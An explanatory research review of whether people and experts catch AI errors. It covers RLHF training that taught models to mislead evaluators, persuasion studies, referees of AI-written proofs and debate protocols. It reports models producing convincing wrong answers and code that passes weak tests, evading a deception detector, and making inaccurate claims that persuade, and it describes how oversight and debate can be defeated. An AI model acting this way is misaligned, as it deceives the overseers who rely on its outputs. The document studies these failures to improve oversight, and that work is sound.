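Something similar happened with code. Evaluators wrote three to five tests for each program. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass them all. On one problem, the trained model's program got past the evaluator even though it passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% but didn't get past the evaluator. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate, named parts, so people who couldn't follow the code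 had to rely on their tests. The programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Software did no better at finding these errors. Earlier researchers had built a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them in response to a hidden trigger, but a similar detector did little better than chance on Wen's trained model. Tests on models deliberately trained to mislead may therefore be a poor guide to models that became misleading by accident.

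### A dispute over the set-up

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the code behind the experiment and argues that much of the effect may come from mistakes in it. The reward models for the reading task were not given the story, so they could only reward arguments for sounding right. The model in training was given only about the first 482 tokens of each story, roughly a tenth. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened stories with the full ones, it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle the question. In their reruns of the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

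They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but used a newer model that reasoned before it answered, and gave both it and the reward model the full stories. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as it had in their rerun of the original.

A second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that shortened inputs are common in the software many companies use for such training, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text.

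The reply is reasonable for the reward model, because many real raters can't check what they approve. But it doesn't explain why the model being trained should not see the story. People worry about RLHF because a model that could learn to be right might learn to sound right instead. Most of the time, Wen's reading model had no way to work out the right answer, so better writing was almost the only way to increase its reward. In the formula, *c* was stuck near one half, so only *t* and *f* could change.

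But the critique doesn't show that the effect disappears in a realistic set-up, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. Their improved model was still wrong on 28% of questions, and nobody knows how many of those answers a person with three minutes to check each one would have accepted, or whether training raised that number. They also looked for a case in which the training reward rises while accuracy falls, but Wen's claim doesn't require accuracy to fall. Wrong answers can become more convincing while accuracy stays flat or improves.

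The programming result is less affected. The training software cut off about a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But in the second version of their critique, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programming. They also accept that, in general, optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products optimised for user feedback. They think paid raters differ from users in an important way.

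### Newer models and training methods

Both teams used models that are small and old by 2026 standards, and nobody appears to have repeated the human part of the experiment with a newer one. Developers now also train models on many problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics with known answers and code with tests. The training reward for these problems should be close to the true reward, as it was in Wen's control, so judge hacking should be less common. But Wen's programming reward was also automatic, and it failed because it used only two easy tests, which an incorrect program can pass. Answers to questions about law or politics have no such tests, so a person or a model judge still has to rate them.

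Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. As far as they could tell, the two differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after the initial stage of learning from text. When told to argue for a political position, the newer version shifted people's opinions by 3.5 percentage points more, but the share of its factual claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. We would expect this if training had favoured convincing answers over correct ones. But OpenAI's methods aren't public, so the comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible, or whether human ratings contributed.

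### Persuasive methods and accurate claims

That comparison was part of a larger project, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation. An automatic fact-checker rated 466,769 of the models' claims. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate.

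The team tried eight sets of instructions, including ones to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. The most effective, an instruction to focus on facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. This instruction also made some models less accurate. With the newer GPT-4o, the number of claims per conversation rose from fewer than 10 to more than 25, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation therefore rose from at most 2 to at least 9, while the number of accurate ones rose from at most 8 to at least 15.

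Hackenburg and colleagues also built a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This method resembles RLHF but selects among a model's replies without changing the model. For openly available models, the method increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

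More persuasive models aren't always less accurate. Among models with the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate but no more persuasive.

When researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive, so being false doesn't seem to make a claim more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a conversation probably runs out of ones it knows and adds claims that merely sound right. If so, inaccuracy is a side effect of rewarding models for making more claims without penalising errors.

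### Quantity and speed

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. In three of their four experiments, people chatted by text about one of ten British policy questions without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for members of the public, 6.9 for professional charity canvassers and 8.3 for 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the questions and done about eight hours of paid research, and they were competing for prizes of up to £1,000.

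Forty-three of the debaters debated again after studying the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have written in their place. They shifted opinions by 9.7 points, not significantly more than before, and the AI still shifted them by 4.1 points more.

When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, it lost its lead and was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also reduced the number of factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

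The experiment can't show why adding claims makes a case more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular reader cares about. In both cases readers would be responding to the content of the claims. But they may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, much as Steyvers's participants did with longer explanations. That would be worse for people who judge models, since a model can list many arguments for a wrong answer as quickly as for a right one. The experiment also changed speed and length together.

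The study also gives some direct evidence on whether people notice false claims. Participants rated how much they felt their partner had "lied or made things up", and these ratings had almost no relationship to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

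### Persuasion with an answer key

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used questions with right answers to test persuasion. In their main experiment, people answered ten two-option quiz questions while chatting with either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers secretly told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned option. Nobody was allowed to search the web.

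| Persuader | Followed towards the right answer | Followed towards the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |

The last column is the false positive rate. Claude got wrong answers accepted about ten points more often than people did, but right answers only three and a half points more often. Claude had less room to outdo the human persuaders on right answers, which many quiz takers would have chosen anyway. Even so, quiz takers accepted Claude's wrong answers less than half the time, a lower rate than in most of the experiments with accidental errors. They knew that their partner might be unhelpful, and they could probably answer some of the questions themselves. Claude's influence also weakened during the quiz, but the human persuaders' influence didn't.

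Liu's team thinks Claude may have been more persuasive because it expressed more conviction. This would fit the finding that raters approve assertive answers. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the AI models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and differences in such wording didn't explain why the models were more persuasive. An assertive tone may help more with a short trivia question than in a long discussion full of evidence.

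### What persuasion studies leave out

Most of these studies measure changes in attitude, not failures to detect errors. There is no answer key for whether a government should adopt a policy, and someone who hears 25 relevant and mostly accurate facts may be right to change their mind. Even the finding about false claims is only indirect evidence, because participants gave one overall impression after a conversation and nobody had asked them to check anything. A rater looking for mistakes in a particular answer might do better, though Wen's evaluators did this and still missed most of the mistakes in the reading task. Researchers in the persuasion studies also told their models to persuade, so the results can show what a model can do when asked, but not whether ordinary training makes it do the same unasked.

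Persuasion in a paid experiment may also not carry over to everyday life. The conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long discussing policy with a chatbot unless they were paid. The human persuaders were strangers who couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A friend or doctor might do much better. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI had also increased donations to a charity by over three times as much as the canvassers had, but a few months later there was no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

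These are good reasons to doubt that chatbots will easily change how a country votes. They are less reassuring about the people who rate models, because raters are also paid to read a stranger's text under time pressure. If a rater changes their mind a month later, the model may already have been trained on the original rating.

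## Do experts catch what non-experts miss?

A rater who knows the subject should do better than most of the people described so far. A surgeon can recognize a false premise about surgery immediately, whereas a lay person has to suspect it and then look it up. Specialists also know where arguments in their field usually go wrong. But expertise doesn't give raters more time to check, and a doctor may still rely on an answer that is already on the screen.

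Mathematicians can usually settle whether a proof is valid. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) gives the example of Nelson's 2011 claim that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict one another, which went against what the field believed. Someone pointed out a subtle flaw in the argument, and Nelson agreed and withdrew the claim.

### The smell of a proof

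Klowden, who comes from the study of art, and Tao, a mathematician, describe how an experienced reader of mathematics usually gets an impression of whether an argument is convincing before checking every line. They call this the argument's smell. An argument makes a better impression if it explains why the result is true, and if the reader can tell which step is crucial, which ideas are new and which parts are routine. Understanding the argument this way also helps the reader judge how much an error matters. One wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, but if the strategy is clear and resembles earlier successes, someone can probably fix the error.

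A proof's "smell", the first impression it gives a reader, is useful evidence when people write the proofs. Mathematicians with a feel for their subject tend to write largely correct arguments, while those without it tend to leave superficial faults that put a reader on guard. Language models learn to produce text that looks like a correct proof, so they leave fewer of these faults, and a good first impression is weaker evidence that the proof is correct. Klowden and Tao note that a model's proof can look flawless and still contain a blunder as basic as claiming that all odd numbers are prime. The alternative is to check every line, which is slow when papers in some fields run past a hundred pages. Even with human work, referees consistently do this only for the most important results.

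Klowden and Tao also use "odorless" in a different sense, for proofs that are correct, perhaps even machine-checked, but give little insight. Such a proof would still be awkward to referee, because if nothing in the text shows which step the argument depends on most, the reader can't decide where to be careful.

All this is an argument from experience, and Klowden and Tao don't measure how often mathematicians are fooled. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) indirectly supports the idea that habits formed on human proofs fit model proofs badly. The study had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* and compared their citations with those in a classic English edition. Of all the results cited in either of two proofs, on average 68% appeared in both when the proofs came from two runs of the same model, but only 37% did when one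 proof came from a model and the other from the human text. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions, postulates and other starting points, compared with 13% in the human text. A reader who expects a proof to cite familiar theorems therefore has to follow a longer chain of small steps.

Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest of the three models, made 26 confirmed errors in 1,395 proofs. The errors were on propositions whose human proofs average 755 words, compared with 153 words for propositions where the model cited exactly what the human text cited. So the mistakes were mostly in the proofs that take longest to check. The model may have made more errors, since the two human experts read only the proofs that an AI checker marked as wrong and a sample of those that took a different approach from Euclid's.

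### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians began testing AI systems on questions from their own research. *First Proof* (2026) set ten such questions, with the answers encrypted, and had no formal grading scheme. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers soon found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to check.

In June, for *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten new problems to four systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs that university teams had built on top of public models. Each problem came from mathematicians who already had a complete, unpublished proof of at most eight pages. The systems produced 39 solutions (one was missing because of a technical fault). Thirty specialists recruited as referees, three per problem, graded them. Two or three people read each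 solution without knowing which system had written it.

Referees graded each solution as essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. Revisions were minor if the referee would trust a mathematician who knew the area to fix the error without anyone checking the fix. Solutions that needed only minor revisions passed, as did correct solutions, however badly written.

The systems produced at least one passing solution for seven of the ten problems. For two others, the best grade was "major revisions". No system made substantial progress on the last problem, which was in metric geometry. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the best system's score at six or seven out of ten.

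The referees repeatedly complained that solutions worked through the routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest step, sometimes saying that it followed from "standard arguments". Some solutions cited papers for results that those papers don't contain. A lay reader would see several pages of careful reasoning with references, but a specialist knows which step ought to be hard and notices when it is missing. One problem was close to something that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had already published. Only someone who knew his paper would notice that several solutions borrowed from it without citing it, in places line by line and with the same labels.

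The conditions favoured the referees. They knew that an AI system had written every solution, which gave them good reason to be suspicious. The solutions were at most twelve pages long, the referees could ask other specialists about the mathematics, and each verdict relied on more than one reader. A mathematician who receives one model-written proof by email has none of these advantages.

The exercise also can't show how many errors the referees missed, because their verdicts served as the ground truth. If everyone who read a solution overlooked the same gap, it passed. The referees' reports do give some idea of how sparse the errors were. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test for automatic checkers that uses 16 of the solutions and leaves out one system whose proofs each contained many errors. Thirteen of the 16 were flawed, with 24 recorded errors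 between them, or fewer than two each on average. Some referees may have stopped at the first fatal error, so the count may be low, but a reader could probably still check most of such a proof closely and find nothing wrong.

### Mistakes that turned up later

Other evidence comes from people who found errors that an earlier check had missed. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe OSVerify, a program they built in which one model proposes possible errors in a proof and another decides whether each is real and serious. They ran it on eleven preprints, in each of which OpenAI claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics, and report that it found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions held after the papers were revised.

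Nie and colleagues claim that OpenAI's internal models overlooked the eleven mistakes, not that expert reviewers did. Shurui Liu (2026) writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that OpenAI's "internal review" had missed them, which sounds like people, but a table in the same notes also attributes the oversight to a model. Liu co-wrote the OSVerify paper, so both accounts come from people with an interest in the tool's success. Neither account names the experts who confirmed the findings. The errors may well be real, but the team's suggestion that human readers would have struggled to find them is an untested guess.

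OSVerify also found an error in an early draft of an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. According to Nie and colleagues, human reviewers and twelve rounds of AI review had missed the error. Shurui Liu, who was also an author of that proof, mentions only the AI rounds.

He also describes OpenAI's release in October 2026 of 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, about half of them unverified. Within days, three had been withdrawn over a sign error and fourteen had been revised. These numbers can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many mathematicians had read the manuscripts by then, or how many manuscripts they had read. Experts can also misjudge a result's novelty. Scientific American reports that an OpenAI paper in group theory stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio, a specialist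 at Cambridge, but that he found it less original than it had first appeared once he read it as he would a human's work.

Missed errors are fairly common in research papers generally. In *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, people checked 316 problems that an AI system had flagged in mathematical optimisation papers and confirmed 263 of them. Of the reviewers and chairs who answered a survey, 47% agreed that the AI had found concerns a human reviewer would struggle to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. The survey collected opinions about what each would catch and did not measure how often reviewers accept a flawed argument they have read.

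### Planted and labelled errors

To measure what experts miss, researchers need to know where the errors are. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, put together five datasets of long answers, some right and some wrong, with expert labels. (Recchia and Mangat also led the experiment with the freelancers.) The errors came about in different ways:

- **Mathematics and science problems.** GPT-4 inserted an error into each of 95 worked solutions, and the team reviewed and corrected the results.
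- **Graduate-level science.** For 191 questions, specialists, most of them with PhDs, started from flawed solutions drafted by GPT-4. They usually rewrote them so that a non-expert with a search engine would still be fooled.
- **Programming.** Half of 648 problems came with a correct program by a human. The other half came with one in which GPT-4 had planted a bug that it then failed to spot when asked to check the code.
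- **Law, surgery and Lojban.** Two or three specialists marked every sentence of 452 arguments by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had argued for both the right and the wrong answers.
- **Medical exam questions.** Clinicians assessed answers in which GPT-4 had made its own mistakes.

For most of these tasks, the team compared specialists' judgments with the final labels. In the table, "error explained" is the share of flawed items for which the specialist described the problem recorded in the reference notes.

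| What the specialist checked | Right items accepted | Wrong items accepted | Error explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 99% | 2% | not measured |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 93% | 8% | 60% |
| Sentences on surgery (vote of three clinicians) | 92% | 10% | 85% |
| Sentences on Lojban | 99% | 13% | 87% |
| Sentences on law | 96% | 18% | 59% |
| Answers to medical exam questions | 92% | 56% | 34% |

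In law, surgery and Lojban, the specialists classified about nine sentences in ten correctly, whereas the freelancers, after their research, had done no better than if they had copied GPT-4. The comparison is only rough, because judging one sentence is a different task from choosing between two answers. The scoring also favored the specialists, because it excluded the 18% of sentences in which only one of the reviewers had seen a problem. Specialists who disagree that often will also disagree about real cases, where nobody removes the doubtful sentences first.

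The programmers' 2% is far lower than the rates in Wen's experiment. But GPT-4 had inserted these bugs into otherwise sound human-written code, whereas Wen's programmers checked code that a model had written from scratch.

In law, the specialist rejected 82% of the flawed sentences but gave the expected reason for only 59%. Some explanations may have been wrongly counted as mismatches, since lawyers can object to the same sentence on different grounds, and a model decided whether two explanations matched. But where the mismatch is real, the specialist was right by luck or instinct and may not catch the next error of the same kind.

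The lowest score was for arguments that reached the right verdict on a program through faulty reasoning. Programmers identified the expected flaw in only 26% of these. Models also missed subtle errors in such arguments, and both programmers and models did better when the conclusion was wrong. Readers who see a wrong conclusion know there must be a mistake, but without that hint, even a specialist may stop looking. The low score may also partly reflect differences in judgment, because the programmers often disagreed about what was wrong with an argument.

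Recchia and colleagues gave the same tasks to five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The human specialist was clearly better than all of them on Lojban, possibly because there is little Lojban text for a model to learn from. In law and surgery, the best models did about as well as the specialists. On the medical exam questions, nearly all the models beat the clinician. These models are old by now, and newer ones may do at least as well as the specialist on Lojban.

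### Doctors and a model that was usually wrong

The medical result came from practising clinicians who had time and could search the web. The team chose 319 questions from MedQA, a collection of exam questions with five options each. GPT-4 had answered only 20% of them correctly. For every question, two clinicians read GPT-4's long answer, assessed its reasoning and gave their own answer. They reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. One clinician did the whole set, and nine others shared the second reading.

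The table gives the results of a single clinician, who accepted 56% of the wrong answers. Lay people accepted only slightly more in the studies by Recchia's and Si's teams (62% and 65%), although the clinician's questions were much harder. The clinician's verdicts were correct 58% of the time. Rejecting every answer would have been correct 72% of the time, but the clinicians didn't know at first that the model was so unreliable on these questions.

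The team warned the clinicians after question 149. The agreement with GPT-4 of the clinician who did the whole set then fell from 69% to 58%, and agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. This is what one would expect if the clinician had been deferring to the model and stopped. But the nine who shared the second reading agreed with GPT-4 54% of the time both before and after the warning. The researchers also didn't assign the warning at random. It came with the later questions, which seem to have been less contentious, and after the first clinician had had a good deal of practice.

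Every clinician saw GPT-4's answer, so it is hard to separate its influence from mistakes they would have made anyway. A randomised trial could do so by giving some doctors wrong advice and others none. The answer key is also a problem, because it follows American practice and most of the clinicians had trained in Britain. The team therefore left out 97 questions on which neither clinician had chosen the official answer. If the key was right about some of those, the clinicians missed more errors than the 56% suggests.

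Recchia and colleagues think several clinicians together might have done better than one. The surgery result, which came from a vote of three, is consistent with this, but the two tasks were too different to compare directly.

### The cost of expert reading

Even experts who catch errors need time to find them, and models can write proofs much faster than anyone can referee them. Nie and colleagues cite the mathematician Henry Cohn's warning that people who produce AI-generated solutions without verifying them may shift substantial work onto other researchers.

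First Proof's third batch, released on 14 October 2026, included the burden of reading an incorrect proof in its evaluation (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that scores ran from −1 to 1, and that a system based on Claude Opus 5.5 received zero for each of the five problems it declined to attempt. Submitting nothing could therefore score better than submitting a bad proof. The best of the five systems had nine solutions out of ten counted as correct, and GPT-6 Astra had seven, though solutions with small errors that were easy to fix could still count. The problems and the scoring had both changed since the June batch, so comparing the two batches can't show how fast the systems improved.

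An automatic filter can save experts some reading. Let *c* again be the share of solutions that are right, and let *t* and *f* now be the shares of right and wrong ones that the filter passes on to the experts. Nie and colleagues show that for each right solution that reaches them, the experts will read, on average:

solutions read = 1 + (1 − *c*) × *f* / (*c* × *t*)

If 5% of solutions are right and there is no filter, a reader has to check 20 on average to find a right one. On problems from First Proof, OSVerify running on a fairly weak model rejected 58% of the wrong solutions while losing at most 5% of the right ones, which would reduce the number to about 9. A simpler filter, a vote among 16 verdicts by the same model, rejected 36% of the wrong solutions and would reduce it to about 14. Both figures are somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the cut-off on the same solutions it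 used to measure the result.

Even with the better filter, about 89% of the solutions that reach the experts are wrong. Suppose an expert accepts every right solution and one in ten wrong ones, which is roughly the rate for surgery in the table. They would approve 0.84 wrong solutions for each right one, so 46% of the solutions they approved would be wrong. A second, equally good expert whose oversights were independent of the first's would cut this to about 8%. In practice, two specialists with similar training who read the same smooth text will probably overlook some of the same errors.

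## Why might a debate between two models help a judge who knows less?

Every expert who checks a proof has to read all of it. A judge could manage with less time, and perhaps less knowledge, if someone who wanted the proof to fail pointed to the faulty line. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed getting this help from a second model. Two copies of a model each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most useful true things. The debate is zero-sum, so each copy earns reward by exposing the other's errors. The hope is that many such debates will train the model to give answers that hold up to criticism, and that it can then answer without debating.

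"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins, and the judge has only had to settle the passport question. Alice also loses if she switches to Hawaii, because Bali still beats her original answer, Alaska.

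A full comparison would be a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single branch of it. If both sides always choose their best move, that branch leads to the same result as the full tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur who can't assess a master's individual moves can still count the score at the end.

### A small debate, move by move

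One of their mathematical examples is about counting prime numbers, and it works on a small scale too. There are 18 primes between 1 and 64. Suppose Alice claims there are 19. She must then split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob says which count is wrong, and Alice has to split that half.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | The half Bob challenges |
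|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 51 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 51 is prime. The judge sees that it is 3 × 17, and Bob wins. A different lie wouldn't have helped her, because if a total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. If she had truthfully said 18, she could have given the right count for any half Bob challenged, and the debate would have ended on a true claim.

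The judge only has to check six additions and one number. Doubling the range adds one round, so a debate about the first billion numbers would take about 30 rounds.

### The result from complexity theory

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems need, to work out how much debate could help a judge. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a program can test whether a 100-digit number is prime, but no known program of this kind can count the primes up to that number.

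On its own, this judge can only answer questions in the class P, those it can compute directly. With one adviser who supplies an argument, it can answer questions in NP, where every right "yes" has a proof short enough for the judge to check. In a debate, Alice's claim holds if she has an opening statement *x*₁ such that, whatever Bob replies (*x*₂), she has a further statement *x*₃, and so on, until the judge *H* accepts:

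∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … *H*(question, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = accept

With a polynomial number of moves, questions of this form make up PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include counting primes and finding the winner of a board game of limited length when both sides play perfectly. By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play by the debaters leads to the right answer.

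Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, and it leaves a lot out. The judge in the theorem is a program chosen to suit the problem, and it makes no mistakes. The debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime debate, Bob could challenge the right half only because he knew the correct counts, which would take a great deal of computation for a large range. Someone also has to train real models to play close to optimally.

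The proposal also depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle whether this is true in a given setting, but they give an example of why it might be. Alice and Bob can see a photo of a cat and the judge can't. Alice says a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to claim the animal is a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, there would also be green above or below it. Bob has to make each new lie fit everything around it, while Alice can describe what she sees.

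The premise is less plausible if the judge already believes the lie, because people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they agree with (belief bias). Irving and colleagues also wonder how a judge would cope with a proof thousands of pages long in an unfamiliar field. The debate might narrow to whether "left adjoints are unique" and two other agreed statements together imply that some particular object is unique. A person can check that logic without knowing what a left adjoint is, but Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about relying on it. Kenton's team said experiments with hidden passages leave out this gap in reasoning.

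### Flaws that neither side can find

Two years later, *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) described debates between people about physics questions, with judges who knew less physics than the debaters. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and used ambiguous words, so the team changed the rules to stop them. For instance, cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has been said since, which makes it risky for the opponent to change the meaning of a word halfway through.

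Researchers studying debate found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the false step. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which.

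Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. Suppose Alice must defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, and claims that A is true and that A implies F. Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is false. It is the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Alice then defends each claim in a similar way. After ten rounds, she has an argument with 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false.

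Bob can only say that each step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false one. Suppose the judge starts out 50% confident that the argument is sound, checks 100 steps at random and finds nothing wrong. A sound argument would always pass this test, and Alice's flawed one would pass about 90% of the time, so the judge's confidence should rise only to 53%. The judge also cannot side with Bob just because he insists there is an error, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

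The RSA example probably wouldn't fool anyone for long, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find and a mistake in a short proof isn't. But Barnes and Christiano say they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, and that these looked much like honest ones. Two of the honest arguments had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out. Among the steps that the debaters had broken down furthest, their largest disagreement was over whether a claim was almost certain or 96% likely. A judge would need to be extremely precise to tell these apart, but the difference matters in a long argument. If 30 independent steps each had a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be only 29%.

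Bob might try to argue that Alice's whole approach looks suspicious. An expert may well share that suspicion, much as a mathematician can sense that something is wrong with a proof, but may not be able to justify it to a lay person. It is less certain how often experts would fail to find the flaw. When a reader asked in the discussion under the post whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts, the answer was "not systematically".

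The problem makes the PSPACE theorem much less promising. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only arguments that are short enough for the debaters to check in full, or robust enough to survive a few errors. They think many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

### Writing out every step

One response is to require the full argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which one model, Alice, writes out all her reasoning in steps small enough for a person to check. The other, Bob, looks for a wrong step, and the judge checks only the step he names. Alice can no longer hide a flaw, because Bob can go through every step and predict how a person would judge it. The honest side can therefore win with a polynomial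 amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

They also allow for judges who disagree with one another. In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters judge whether the flaw is there, and Alice wins if the share who see it is close enough to her prediction.

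The number of human judgments needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in the raters' answers. Even if a one-point shift in those answers changes the probability of the final result by at most one point, the constants in the published protocol would require about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The team presumably chose those constants to simplify the proof, so a practical version might need far fewer answers.

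A harder requirement is that a complete argument must exist in steps that people can check, and the model must be able to write it. For software, this would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works. Writing such an argument may be impossible when a model has reached its answer by something like an expert's intuition. The protocol also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) examines whether the second debater is necessary by studying similarly efficient protocols with only one arguer.

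### Betting on probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to short debates but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is and how they are connected, for example that two claims are each 50% likely but can't both be true. Alice picks a subclaim to pursue and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She earns points in proportion to his error if she is right and loses them if she is wrong. The rules measure Bob's error against his own later estimates, except in the last round, when they use the human judge's verdict.

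Bob can beat the obfuscated argument with 1,024 steps without knowing where the flaw is. He knows that F is false, so he gives it a probability of 0%. He gives Alice's first two claims 50% each and adds that exactly one of them is true. Whichever she pursues, he gives its two parts 75% each, then 87.5% in the next round, and so on up to 99.9% for a single step. These numbers are consistent, so Alice can't catch him in a contradiction. If she bets that 99.9% is too low, she will nearly always gain about a thousandth of a point, but one time in 1,024 she will lose almost a whole point, so on average she gains nothing.

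Alice can still win if she is honest and knows the answers. If Bob gives a true claim too low a probability, she bets against him and keeps the debate on that claim. Eventually he has to raise his estimate or let the human judge decide, and she wins the bet either way. Later rounds are worth more than earlier ones, so this win outweighs any earlier losses.

For this to work, Alice must be able to answer every subquestion. Her argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The paper defines stability with a number, ρ. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing.

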